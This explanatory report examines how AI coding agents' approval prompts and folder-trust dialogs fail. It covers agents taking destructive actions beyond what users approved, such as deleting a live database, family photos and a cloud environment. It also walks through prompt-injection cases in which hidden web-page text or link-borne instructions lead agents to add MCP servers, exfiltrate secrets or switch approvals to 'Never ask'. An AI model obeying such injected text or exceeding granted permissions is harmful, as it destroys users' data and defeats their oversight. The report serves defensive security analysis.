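Long commands are the hardest of these cases to handle. A prompt that displays several thousand characters is accurate, but few people will read to the end. Shortening the text makes it readable but hides part of the action. A harness could instead withhold the approval option for any action it can't show in full. Anthropic already applies a rule like this to Claude Code's "don't ask again" answer.

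### Folder trust that also starts programs

The folder-trust dialog can mislead in a different way, by omitting the most important effect of accepting it even when everything it says is true. *TrustFall* (2026), a report from the AI-security company Adversa AI, examines this dialog in four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, accepting the dialog can immediately start MCP servers that the project itself defines.

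For example, a developer downloads a small library and opens it in Claude Code. A dialog asks whether they trust the project. They press Enter and the normal Claude Code screen appears, but Claude Code has also started an MCP server defined in the library's project configuration. The server is called "linter", the usual word for a tool that finds mistakes in code. It has the developer's access rights, so it can read private keys and code from unrelated projects and send them to someone else. The model has not proposed a tool call yet, so the harness has had no call to check against its permission rules.

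Adversa AI found that a project's own settings can approve such servers in advance, so Claude Code skips its separate prompt for them. One setting approves every server in the project, and another approves the servers on a list. Both settings are in a file downloaded with the project, so the project's author can approve their own server for the user. The server's code can also be written directly in the configuration, so a reviewer looking for suspicious script files would find none.

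A third setting pre-approves particular tool calls. It is less direct, because nothing happens until the model makes one of those calls, but the user still sees no prompt.

The four dialogs give the user very different amounts of information:

| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
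| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative. Its list of server names gives a careful reader something to inspect, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. But a name is weak evidence because the attacker chooses it, and "linter" would look ordinary in a list. To judge the risk, a user would need to know what the server runs.

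All four dialogs preselect the answer that grants trust, so a user who presses Enter without reading accepts in every product. A list of servers plausibly leads more users to refuse, but Adversa AI only compared the dialogs and did not test how people respond to them.

### How Claude Code's trust dialog changed

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and it offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder with MCP servers disabled, or refuse. The newer dialog reads "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It has no warning about MCP servers and no option to trust the folder with them disabled. Adversa AI confirmed this behaviour in version 2.1.129.

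The new dialog does tell the user that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Someone who trusts a project's author may well expect the agent to run that author's code at some point. But the wording suggests that the agent will do so in the course of its work and within that folder. An MCP server starts at once, before the user has asked for anything, and it can reach any file the user can. Adversa AI's criticism of the wording is therefore fair on both timing and scope.

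Adversa AI also compares the dialog with how Claude Code handles bypass-permissions mode. If a project's settings request this mode, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. A project that approves its own MCP servers triggers no such warning, although Adversa AI considers that setting more dangerous.

It is debatable whether starting an MCP server is "more dangerous" than bypass-permissions mode, since in that mode the agent can run any shell command the user could, and the possible damage is about the same. The difference is that the model must first generate a harmful command, which it might refuse to do, whereas an MCP server starts without the model. That still seems a good reason to give the two settings similar warnings. Anthropic declined the report because it considers trusting a folder to be consent to the folder's whole configuration.

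### Automated builds

Many software teams use a server that builds and tests each proposed change to their code. Anthropic publishes a GitHub add-on that runs Claude Code as part of this process. Claude Code skips the folder-trust dialog there because the build server has no terminal and no user to read it.

The add-on also enables the project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker doesn't need the setting that approves them. A stranger can propose a change that contains a server definition, and if the team's build runs Claude Code on that change, the server starts. Adversa AI tested this on its own project. Within seconds of the build starting, the researchers received a copy of the build server's environment variables (named values that programs use for settings and often for passwords), including a fake secret they had planted.

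The risk is lower if the build runs Claude Code only on changes that a colleague has already reviewed, since a stranger then has no easy way in. It is also lower if the build server holds no valuable passwords, because there is less to steal. But a team that relied on the trust dialog for protection would have none here, since the dialog never appears. This is strictly a missing approval rather than a misused one, because nobody trusted the stranger's version of the folder.

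### Buttons that appear after the change

In Wiz's tests of Windsurf, the agent wrote the edit to disk before displaying Accept and Reject buttons. "Accept" suggests that the change is still pending. Amazon Q Developer also wrote the edit first, but it then offered an Undo option, which correctly indicated that the change had already been made.

An undo button can't replace approval, because the action can have consequences before the user clicks it. In the Windsurf test, the edit added an attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the computer. A user who spends a minute reading the change before clicking Reject gives the attacker a minute to log in. Removing the key afterwards does not undo the copying of files or remove programs the attacker installed. Wiz does not report whether clicking Reject restored the original list.

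When the user is away, an agent that waits for approval leaves the file unchanged, but one that writes first leaves its change in place until the user returns and notices it.

An agent can reasonably write to a file before the user reviews the change if the edit has no effect until someone uses the file and the old version remains available. When an agent edits source code that git already tracks, a developer can compare the versions and restore the old one, and reviewing ten edits together may be easier than answering ten prompts. Claude Code users choose this way of working when they turn on accept-edits mode. A login file doesn't meet the first condition, because the computer may read it at any moment. The danger in Windsurf and Amazon Q came from treating such a file like ordinary project code.

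AWS has since fixed Amazon Q in version 1.69.0 of its language server, a background component that updates automatically unless the user's network blocks it. Wiz tested version 1.9566 of Windsurf. Windsurf's developer, Cognition, acknowledged the report on 23 June 2026, but Wiz had heard nothing about a fix when it published.

### A confirmation that made no difference

AWS's coding environment, Kiro, showed an approval prompt before the action, but the prompt didn't control it. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes the flaw, which Fishbein found with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. A user asked Kiro to read a web page, and Kiro asked for permission to fetch it. The user agreed, as most people would. The page looked like ordinary technical documentation, but it also contained instructions in text too small and pale to see.

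Kiro followed the hidden instructions and added a new MCP server to its own configuration file. It did this without asking, although it normally asked before risky actions such as running a shell command. Kiro then reloaded the configuration and started the server. The user saw a message that Kiro had written a file, but not the file's contents. In some cases, a pop-up also asked the user to approve the changed MCP configuration, but Kiro loaded it whatever the user answered.

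In effect, the user had approved only fetching a page. In the demonstration, the new server then sent the computer's name, the user's name and the operating system type to the researchers every ten seconds. It could have run any other program with the user's rights.

Fishbein reports that the attack worked within one or two attempts on Kiro 0.9.2 and 0.10.16, but the request in the demonstration told Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions, which made the attack easier. Fishbein says a request to summarise documentation would also be enough, but the published demonstration does not show this. The pop-up's failure doesn't depend on the wording of the request, since a confirmation should work however the change came about.

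Fishbein confirmed that the attack no longer worked in version 0.11.130. Amazon did not issue a CVE for her report. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes a closely related flaw, in which Kiro could write to files that cause commands to run when a user opens a folder. AWS credits that report to another company, Cymulate, and says version 0.11 fixed the flaw. The same change may have fixed both flaws, but AWS doesn't say so. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* had already described the same general route, with an attack on the product's first release through a project's MCP configuration.

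Kiro's approval system has since changed. The release notes for version 1.4.154 describe a menu with three permission modes: Supervised, Accept file changes, and Approve for me. In "Approve for me" mode, Kiro approves routine actions, blocks risky ones, and prompts the user in uncertain cases. Users who choose this mode will see fewer prompts, as with Claude Code's auto mode.

### Instructions that switch off the prompt

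OpenAI's builder for ChatGPT Workspace Agents had a flaw that removed the approval prompt. A Workspace Agent can connect to services such as Outlook and Slack and work on a schedule. A user normally describes the agent in a chat, reviews its configuration, decides which actions need approval, and publishes it. Security researchers at Zenity Labs found that a link could contain this description, and that the builder acted on it as soon as the page opened.

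In the demonstration, the victim clicked a link to the real ChatGPT website while logged in. They saw the builder open and start working. It created an agent, attached the services the victim had already connected to ChatGPT, and changed Outlook's approval setting to "Never ask". It then published the agent, scheduled it to run every five minutes, and started a preview. The preview was a real run with the victim's accounts, and no approval prompt appeared because of the new setting. From then on, the agent checked the victim's inbox for emails from the attacker and carried out the instructions in them.

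The victim had earlier allowed ChatGPT to connect to Outlook, presumably for their own use. The new agent relied on that much more general permission, so OpenAI did not need to show another consent screen. This makes the attack a post-approval failure, even though no prompt contained a false statement. The attack required a victim with access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected service, which excludes many ChatGPT users.

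Zenity Labs identifies two causes: the builder accepted instructions from a link without confirmation, and those instructions could change the approval settings. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, it removed the part of the web address that carried the instructions, and nobody detected any abuse. The fix blocks instructions sent through a link, but it would not by itself stop the builder from switching off approvals if harmful instructions reached it another way.

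## How long does an approval last, and what does it cover later?

The attack on ChatGPT Workspace Agents worked partly because the victim had once allowed ChatGPT to connect to Outlook, and that permission was still in force when the attacker's agent used it. Some approvals last only a second or so, because the harness runs the command as soon as the user answers the prompt, but a trusted folder can stay trusted for years. The longer an approval lasts, the more likely something the user relied on has changed.

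### Changes between an agent's check and its action

An agent usually acts on information it read earlier, which may have changed since. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting room if it is free on Friday. The agent reads the calendar, the model works out the next step, and the agent sends the booking. If a colleague takes the room while the model is working, the agent acts on an outdated calendar. A user who approves the booking after seeing that the room was free can also be relying on outdated information.

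Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made an early attempt to measure how often this could happen. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated jobs involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. They kept 66, dropping tasks designed to test prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call, since a gap requires at least two calls. They counted a task as vulnerable if, in the correct sequence of calls, an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged, and 56 of the 66 tasks were.

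This figure counts opportunities for failure. The researchers labelled the tasks by hand from the tool sequences and did not change a calendar or inbox while an agent was working. Many stale readings would also do little harm.

They then tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's model. The most effective one merged two risky calls into a single tool, so the model didn't have to process the first result before the second call. In the simulated chat workspace, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Merging is poorly suited to actions that need a decision in between, because neither the model nor a person can check the first result before the second step.

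The other two defences were much less effective. An automatic monitor that judged pairs of tools by their descriptions caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. With all three defences together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The paper doesn't explain why only 12% of executed runs contained a vulnerability when 55 of the 66 plans did, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

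Agents that operate a web browser have a longer gap between looking at a page and acting on it, because the model may need 5 to 15 seconds to choose each action while the page keeps changing. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that changed on a fixed schedule and on five real websites. In one test, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked. In another test, an advertisement moved into the spot where the agent was about to click.

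All ten agents failed the tests in which a price or other data changed and the tests in which a login code or similar step expired before the agent could complete it. Seven also failed when the page layout changed. The other three identify a button through the page's code instead of its position on the screen, so their click either reaches the intended button or fails. This doesn't help when the ticket's price changes, because the click still reaches the intended button.

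The ticket test comes close to a post-approval failure. No approval prompt appeared, but the user had authorised a purchase up to a stated price and the agent paid more. The researchers also tested a fix on one of the agents. A monitor recorded changes to the page while the model was thinking, and the agent checked for changes just before acting and stopped if it found any. The agent failed all 14 cases without the monitor and none with it, though a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained before the action. Telling the model to watch for changes made no measurable difference.

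A result of zero failures means that the agent took no wrong action, but it may have stopped and alerted the user without buying the ticket. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can trigger the monitor and cause unnecessary interruptions.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action for agents that control a whole desktop by looking at screenshots. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. These figures come from ten tasks with one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on one virtual machine, and a faster model would presumably shorten the delay. They still suggest that a delay of several seconds is normal for this kind of agent. The attacks Xu describes require a hostile program already running in the user's session, which is a much stronger assumption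 than a web page that changes by itself.

A change between an agent's check and its action doesn't always make the action wrong. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has read that a data snapshot passed its checks and is about to put it into use. An audit note might then change the snapshot's version number while leaving it fit for use. A failed check would also change the version number, but in that case the agent should stop. A harness that compares version numbers would block the action in both cases, while one that checks whether the snapshot is still fit for use when the agent acts would block it only after the failed check. The same choice arises with approvals that last for months. If a product asked for approval again after every change, most of the interruptions would be for harmless changes.

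A product can also act on an approval some time after the user gives it. In Kumar's tests of Agno AgentOS and LangGraph, for example, the product ran an action that someone had changed after the reviewer saw it.

### Trusted folders whose contents change

A user's decision to trust a folder can still apply months later. Suppose a developer opens a colleague's project in January and accepts the trust dialog. The project's configuration starts a harmless MCP server. In March, someone steals another team member's password and changes the configuration so that the same server name starts a different program. The developer downloads the latest changes, opens the agent and asks it to fix a test. The agent starts the new program with the developer's access rights, and the developer sees nothing unusual.

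Mindgard found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all behaved this way. It reported the problem to the three vendors in February 2026 and published its findings in May. The details differ between the products:

- In Claude Code, the clearest case involved an MCP server that the user had already approved. After someone changed the command behind the server's name, Claude Code ran the new command in the next session without asking. Mindgard found nine other ways to exploit the same gap through files that travel with the project. Some of them led to running commands, while others exposed data or put text into the model's instructions.
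- In Codex, a change to the project's configuration could alter more than its MCP servers. The same file can influence the sandbox and the rules for when Codex must ask, so a later change could weaken the protections that apply to the rest of the session.
- Gemini CLI, whose first dialog lists the project's MCP servers, loaded later changes to those servers without showing the list again.

All three companies closed the reports without a fix, broadly reasoning that trusting a folder covers its later contents. Mindgard's results apply to the products as of early 2026.

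The attacker needs a way to change a project that the victim already trusts, which rules out most strangers. Mindgard lists a colleague's compromised laptop, a leaked access token and a new maintainer of an open-source project as possible routes. The user's trust extends to later changes by people who had no access to the project when the user approved it. The user has no setting to limit this trust to particular contributors or to changes before a certain date.

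A reviewer might not catch the change before it reaches the developer. The edit can be a single word in a configuration file, among changes to forty other files, and the reviewer may not know that the word determines which program starts on everyone's computer. None of the three products prompted the user to look at the configuration again.

Cursor had a very similar flaw, known as MCPoison or CVE-2025-54136. Mindgard reports that the security company Check Point Research published it in August 2025. Cursor asked the user to approve an MCP server but tied the approval to the server's name. After a user approved a harmless server, someone with access to the project could change the command behind that name, and Cursor would run the new command without another prompt. According to Mindgard, Cursor released a fix thirteen days after the disclosure and now asks for approval again when the configuration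 changes.

The comparison is strongest for Claude Code, where the user had also approved a named server and the command behind it changed. It is weaker for Codex, where the user trusted a folder but may never have approved a particular server, so it is less clear which earlier decision the new command contradicts. Still, in both products, an earlier approval allowed a program the user had never seen to start.

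Microsoft's editor VS Code requires users who add an MCP server or change its configuration to confirm that they trust the server before it starts, according to documentation quoted by Mindgard. Mindgard presents this as the control that the three agents lack. But the quoted sentence is about changes that the user makes, and Mindgard does not report testing what happens when the change comes from a colleague.

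How often such a rule would interrupt people depends on what counts as a change. Mindgard argues that MCP settings and hooks usually stay the same for months, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. That seems plausible for a settled project, although Mindgard gives no measurements. Users would see more prompts if changes to the scripts that the configuration refers to also counted, as Mindgard recommends. If they didn't count, an attacker could leave the configuration alone and edit a script that it starts.

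### MCP servers that change their tools

An MCP server can also change while its configuration stays the same. When the harness connects, the server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and the arguments it accepts. The model uses this list to decide what to call. The user may have approved the server, or one of its tools, based on an earlier list.

Suppose a user approves a server whose only tool reads a calendar. A week later, the server's owner releases a new version. The user still sees the same tool name, but its description now contains an instruction for the model to include the text of recent emails whenever it looks up a date. If the harness recorded the approval under the tool's name, the approval still covers the new version.

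The server can also change what the tool does without changing the list. For example, the calendar reader might start keeping a copy of every appointment, while the model and the harness still receive the same list. If the server runs on someone else's computer, the user also has no program file to compare with the earlier version.

The protocol lets servers announce that their list of tools has changed, but a dishonest server can leave the announcement out. To protect the user, a harness has to keep the approved list, compare it with the current one, and decide which differences need a new prompt. Even then, it can only detect changes that appear in the list. A rule like VS Code's, which applies to a server's configuration, does not address this problem, because the configuration only specifies how to start or reach the server.

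Rashidi argues that changes of this kind belong with the other time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. In a survey of 39 papers on the security of coding agents, Rashidi placed two in a category for such flaws and four in a separate category for MCP, and found that researchers treat these as different subjects. Both subjects concern whether something the harness checked earlier is still true when the agent relies on it. But a changed server is harder to catch than a changed web page, because a browser agent can look at the page again just before it clicks, while a harness usually cannot inspect what a remote server will do with a call.

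### What eight agents remember

When a user chooses an answer such as "always allow", the product has to turn it into a rule. The prompt may have shown a particular command, in a particular project, for a reason the user understood, but the rule usually keeps only some of this. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what eight coding agents keep. They traced each approval through the source code, from the user's answer to the file where it was saved to the check that later read the file. They then tested their reading of the code on the running software by changing one detail of an action at a time and seeing whether the agent asked again.

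Four of the eight save rules that let later actions through:

| Agent | What a later action must share with the approved one | Where the rule applies | Exposure after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool, such as the command line | Later sessions | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The program's name | Later sessions | 84% |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | Later sessions, in any project | 12% |
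| OpenCode | The exact command | The same project | 11% |

Of the other four, OpenHands remembers an approval only within the current conversation. Cline and Continue rely on configuration settings, which apply to a type of capability in Cline and to a tool in Continue. Aider stores only refusals, so its saved rules can block an action but not approve one. The comparison did not include Claude Code, whose saved command rules also last into later sessions.

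A permanent approval can cover more than the action the user approved. If a user permanently approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who may read or edit one file, Gemini CLI saves a rule for `chmod` that omits the file name and the new access rights. Later `chmod` commands can then set different rights on other files without a prompt. Goose saves only the name of the tool, so permanently approving one shell command allows every later shell command.

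The last column of the table measures how quickly these rules add up. Let $G_0$ be a fresh set of permissions and $G_h$ the permissions an agent holds after $h$ ordinary tasks. For an action $a$, the exposure is

$$\mathrm{Exposure}(h)=\Pr\left[\,G_h \text{ allows } a \mid G_0 \text{ does not allow } a\,\right]$$

This measure is the share of actions that would need approval in a fresh installation but run without a prompt after $h$ tasks. Zhang and colleagues calculated it with tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public collection of command-line jobs, and tested different actions from those that had produced the permissions. Goose reached 100% after one task. Gemini CLI rose from 12% after one task to 44% after two and 84% after 64. The shares for Codex and OpenCode grew slowly throughout.

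Codex and OpenCode ended up surprisingly close, even though OpenCode requires an exact match and Codex accepts anything with the same opening words. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a rule's strictness on paper doesn't determine how much it allows in practice. That also depends heavily on how similar a user's later work is to their earlier work. A real user would also accumulate permissions at a different rate, because a one-time approval creates no rule and people vary in how often they choose lasting approval.

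The measure also doesn't account for how harmful the newly allowed actions are. A rule may match few ordinary commands and still be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, Codex saves a rule for commands that begin with `python3`, which would let any Python program run. A rule that also included a script's name would be narrower, but it could still allow a different script with the same name in another project.

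Codex's rule is also wider than its place in the table suggests, because Codex keeps these rules in the user's settings instead of in the project. An approval given in one project therefore applies in all of them. Zhang and colleagues reproduced this with Codex's own code. After they saved a rule and loaded it as a new session would, a matching command needed no further approval.

The saved rule affected the sandbox as well as the prompt. In a separate test, Codex's sandbox blocked a command from writing a harmless marker file outside the working folder, but the same write succeeded in the mode that Codex selected because of the saved rule. A user might therefore approve a Python command in a project they know well, and months later a different Python command could run outside the sandbox in a newly downloaded project. The researchers tested these steps one after another and did not run a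 complete attack through the Codex interface. They told the vendor about the issue before publishing.

In a simulated benchmark and live tests of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, attacks generally succeeded more often when the agent still held permissions from earlier, harmless work.

Narrower rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. Even OpenCode's exact match compares only the text of a command. If the command runs a script, a new version of the script will run under the old approval. Wang described the same gap with the `git commit` hook, but a lasting permission leaves much more time for the things a command depends on to change.

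Ending every permission with its task would close most of that gap, but some agents need lasting permissions. An agent that prepares a report every night, for example, runs when nobody is there to answer a prompt, so it depends on permissions that someone gave earlier. A developer at the keyboard has less need for a permission that carries over from one project to the next, and OpenCode shows that a product can save a rule without making it apply everywhere.

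### The Gemini CLI and Codex advisories

Zhang and colleagues cite two security advisories from April 2026 as examples of old permissions remaining in force, but the advisories describe somewhat different problems.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) covers two flaws in Gemini CLI. The first affected headless mode, in which the agent runs without a user present, for example on a server that checks proposed changes to a project. Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded the configuration there, so a stranger could run code on the server by proposing a change that contained hostile settings. As with Claude Code's add-on for automated builds, there was no earlier approval to misuse.

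The second flaw is closer to a misused permission. A team could give Gemini CLI a list of allowed commands, such as `echo`, which only prints text. But if they also turned on `--yolo` mode, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list and would run any command, as if the team had approved them all. An attacker could exploit this with a prompt injection in something the agent read, such as a stranger's bug report.

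Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. Headless mode now requires someone to trust the folder explicitly before Gemini CLI loads its configuration, and the list of allowed commands also applies in `--yolo` mode. The advisory rates the problem 10 out of 10 for severity but says it affects only headless use.

The fix for the first flaw also creates a lasting approval. To restore the old behaviour, a team adds a setting to its automated workflow that marks the folder as trusted. The setting then applies every time the workflow runs, whatever the latest proposed change contains. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, teams should use it directly only if the material comes from trusted people, and should otherwise follow Google's guidance on hardening the workflow first. This is still an improvement, because someone now has to decide to trust the folder. But a team that adds the setting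 while only colleagues contribute would need to remember to review it when the project opens to the public.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-xrxf-jgv3-qmrm* (2026) describes a flaw in Codex version 0.23.0 and earlier. When a user started Codex in a project folder, it loaded the project's configuration without asking for confirmation, and commands in that configuration could run immediately while Codex appeared to start as usual. The US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail*, gives the same description, and neither text mentions a permission from an earlier session. By the time of Mindgard's February 2026 report, Codex asked users whether they trusted a new project, but it loaded later changes to the project's configuration without asking again.

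## Have these failures harmed users outside tests?

Users have lost real data after approving an agent's action. In the best-documented cases, no attacker was involved. The users approved something that sounded harmless, and the agent deleted more than they expected. The evidence that attacks have harmed users is weaker, because much of it comes from demonstrations by researchers.

Demonstrations show that a product can fail under certain conditions, while accident reports show that someone lost something, though often the only evidence is that person's own account. To confirm an attack on a real victim, an investigator would have to show that an outsider caused the harm and that the agent relied on an approval a user had actually given.

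In live tests by Zhang and colleagues, permissions left over from earlier tasks raised the attacks' success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average across 55 cases. But the researchers had picked those tasks to produce the permissions that each attack needed. The figure therefore shows what a well-prepared attacker could gain, and is only weak evidence of how many ordinary users are exposed.

### What 290 public reports describe

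In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first systematic study of agents damaging or leaking files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approval prompts.) They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 205 from bug reports on GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts, and 11 from the US government's vulnerability database. They excluded duplicates and reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

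The reports cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and GitHub's Copilot for 28. Readers can't use these counts to rank the products by safety, because the counts also depend on how many people use each product and where those people complain.

Of 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attack paths), and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. They don't mention contacting users or checking their stories, so "confirmed" seems to mean that the report describes actual damage.

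Among the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% deletion, and 17% leaked secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

The researchers then assigned causes to all 290 reports:

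| Cause | Reports | Share | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | 75% | Safeguards that failed (147); fixed rules that were too loose or too strict (130) |
| Model | 168 | 58% | Wrong action (130); instructions ignored or lost (56); prompt injection (21) |
| User | 105 | 36% | Automatic approval (80); uninformative approval prompts (31) |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because one report can have several causes. For example, a model might propose deleting the wrong folder, the harness might fail to recognise the command as dangerous, and the user might have turned prompts off. The table doesn't show which cause mattered most.

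The categories also reflect a judgement about who or what is responsible. Zhong and colleagues count an uninformative prompt under "user", although the harness produces the prompt. Moving those 31 reports to another category would reduce the user's share.

### How many of the reports involved an approval?

The study doesn't report how many people approved the action that caused the harm. The closest figure is its 31 reports of uninformative prompts, but not all of them describe harmed users. One is a complaint that Codex displayed only the first command in a chain, so the user couldn't review the rest. Another is a security company's demonstration in which Copilot ran a setup script containing malicious code. The prompt showed the script's name but not what the script would do.

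Most of the 80 reports of automatic approval concern a different problem, because these users had turned prompts off. Some reports outside the 31 could still involve an individual approval, because a person can approve an action even when the prompt is not a cause of the harm.

Two of the study's one-line summaries clearly describe harm after a user approved an action. In the first, Claude repeatedly deleted configuration files while a user worked alongside it, and the user approved each deletion without reading the prompt. If the prompts were accurate, this was a lapse of attention by the user.

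In the second case, Gemini CLI deleted documents, downloads and desktop files from a user's home folder after the user clicked "allow always" during a software installation. This case is harder to classify because the summary doesn't include what the prompt showed. If the user permanently allowed the installer and Gemini CLI used that permission to delete personal files, this was a serious post-approval failure. If the prompt named the delete command, the user gave a much broader permission than they probably realised.

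Zhang and colleagues' findings make the first explanation less likely. In the version they examined, Gemini CLI saved a lasting approval under the program's name, so permission for the installer shouldn't have covered a separate delete program. But the user in the report may have had a version that worked differently.

### A live database deleted by an approved command

Alexey Grigorev's accident is much better documented, because he has explained it step by step. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free technical courses. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes using Claude Code to set up a second website on a new laptop.

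Grigorev managed both sites with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, which he had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing site and prepared to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. He stopped the process partway through and asked Claude Code to remove only the new resources, leave the live system alone, and show him a list first.

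While Claude Code was cleaning up, Grigorev copied an archive of the old state file to the new laptop. Claude Code unpacked it into the folder where it was working, and he didn't notice. Terraform's record now pointed to the live site. Claude Code then suggested replacing the one-by-one deletions with a single command that destroys everything listed in the record. Grigorev thought this made sense and agreed. The command deleted the live database, and the cloud service deleted its automatic backups too.

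AWS still had a hidden copy of a backup and took about 24 hours to make it available. Grigorev restored the database from it. He then turned on deletion protection, moved the new site into a separate Terraform project, and set up a nightly backup that doesn't depend on the database.

This is much like Wang's `git commit` example. Grigorev approved a command whose text was accurate, but its effect depended on a live state file that Claude Code had unpacked into the working folder, and he didn't know the file was there. He says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the file there and run the command, because he knew exactly what it would do.

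This case differs from the product flaws described earlier because Grigorev had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts and gave his approval in the conversation instead. A standard prompt showing the command might not have helped, since he already knew which command he was approving. A list of the resources the command would destroy probably would have helped, because it would have included the live database.

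Other accounts leave out much of this sequence. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, attributes the deletion to a set-up mistake on the new laptop and quotes Grigorev as saying he had "over-relied on the AI agent". The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) is labelled "AI generated" and does not mention that Grigorev agreed to the command or that the data was recovered. Anyone using only that summary to count incidents involving user approval would miss this case.

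### Family photos deleted during a clean-up

Venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with the files on a person's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos.

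Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation from a screenshot that Davidov shared. The agent said its script had tried to remove a supposedly empty folder but had deleted the existing photo folder instead. The photos were not in the computer's trash, but Davidov recovered them after Apple's support staff told him about an iCloud feature that could return the files to an earlier state.

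If Claude Cowork deleted the photos under the permission Davidov gave it to remove temporary Office files, this is a clear post-approval failure. But its explanation is about reorganising photos and doesn't mention Office files, so the agent may have deleted the photos in a separate step, under the general access Davidov had given it to the desktop.

The published versions also disagree about who first proposed deleting files. In dev.ua's version, the agent asked for permission. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* says that Davidov granted permission to organise the desktop and delete temporary files, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* says that he asked for those files to be deleted in his original request. The database describes the whole event as alleged. These accounts all draw on what Davidov posted, so they do little to corroborate one another.

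He certainly granted access and probably approved some deletion. The harness's record of the prompt and the command it covered would show exactly what he approved, but none of these accounts includes that record.

### The Amazon outage linked to Kiro

In December 2025, an error involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro interrupted part of the company's cloud service, AWS. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of that report.

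Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). It says the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. It also denies the newspaper's claim of a second such event. Gizmodo quotes the company describing the interruption as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

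Neither account shows that this failure came after a user approved the action. "Allowed" could mean that an engineer approved the deletion, approved a broader task, or only gave Kiro access. In its statement, Amazon doesn't mention anyone approving the action. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers could make changes without the second person's approval that was normally required. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. These details suggest that an approval was missing, though a fuller account of what the engineer saw could change that assessment.

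### Attacks on real victims

Criminals have targeted coding agents outside tests. Zhong and colleagues cite reports by Microsoft and the security company Socket on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a software package that other projects use. Zhong and colleagues don't say whether any victims had approved an agent's command.

An approval could plausibly contribute to such an attack. In a hypothetical example from the study, a user approves an ordinary command to build a project and sees only that command. One of the project's packages contains a hidden script, which reads the user's private login key and changes a start-up file. But a malicious package can also run when a developer installs it by hand, so an attack on someone who uses a coding agent doesn't necessarily involve an approval.

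Zhang and colleagues count the Gemini CLI and Codex flaws from the April 2026 advisories, and one in Meta's assistant Muse, as "recent incidents", but they name no victims in their paper. For Muse, they say a local attacker could have used abilities the user had earlier delegated to the assistant, which doesn't establish that an attack took place.

It is still unknown whether anyone has used a post-approval failure against a real victim. Neither paper was a search for such victims, so their lack of named cases is not evidence that there are none.

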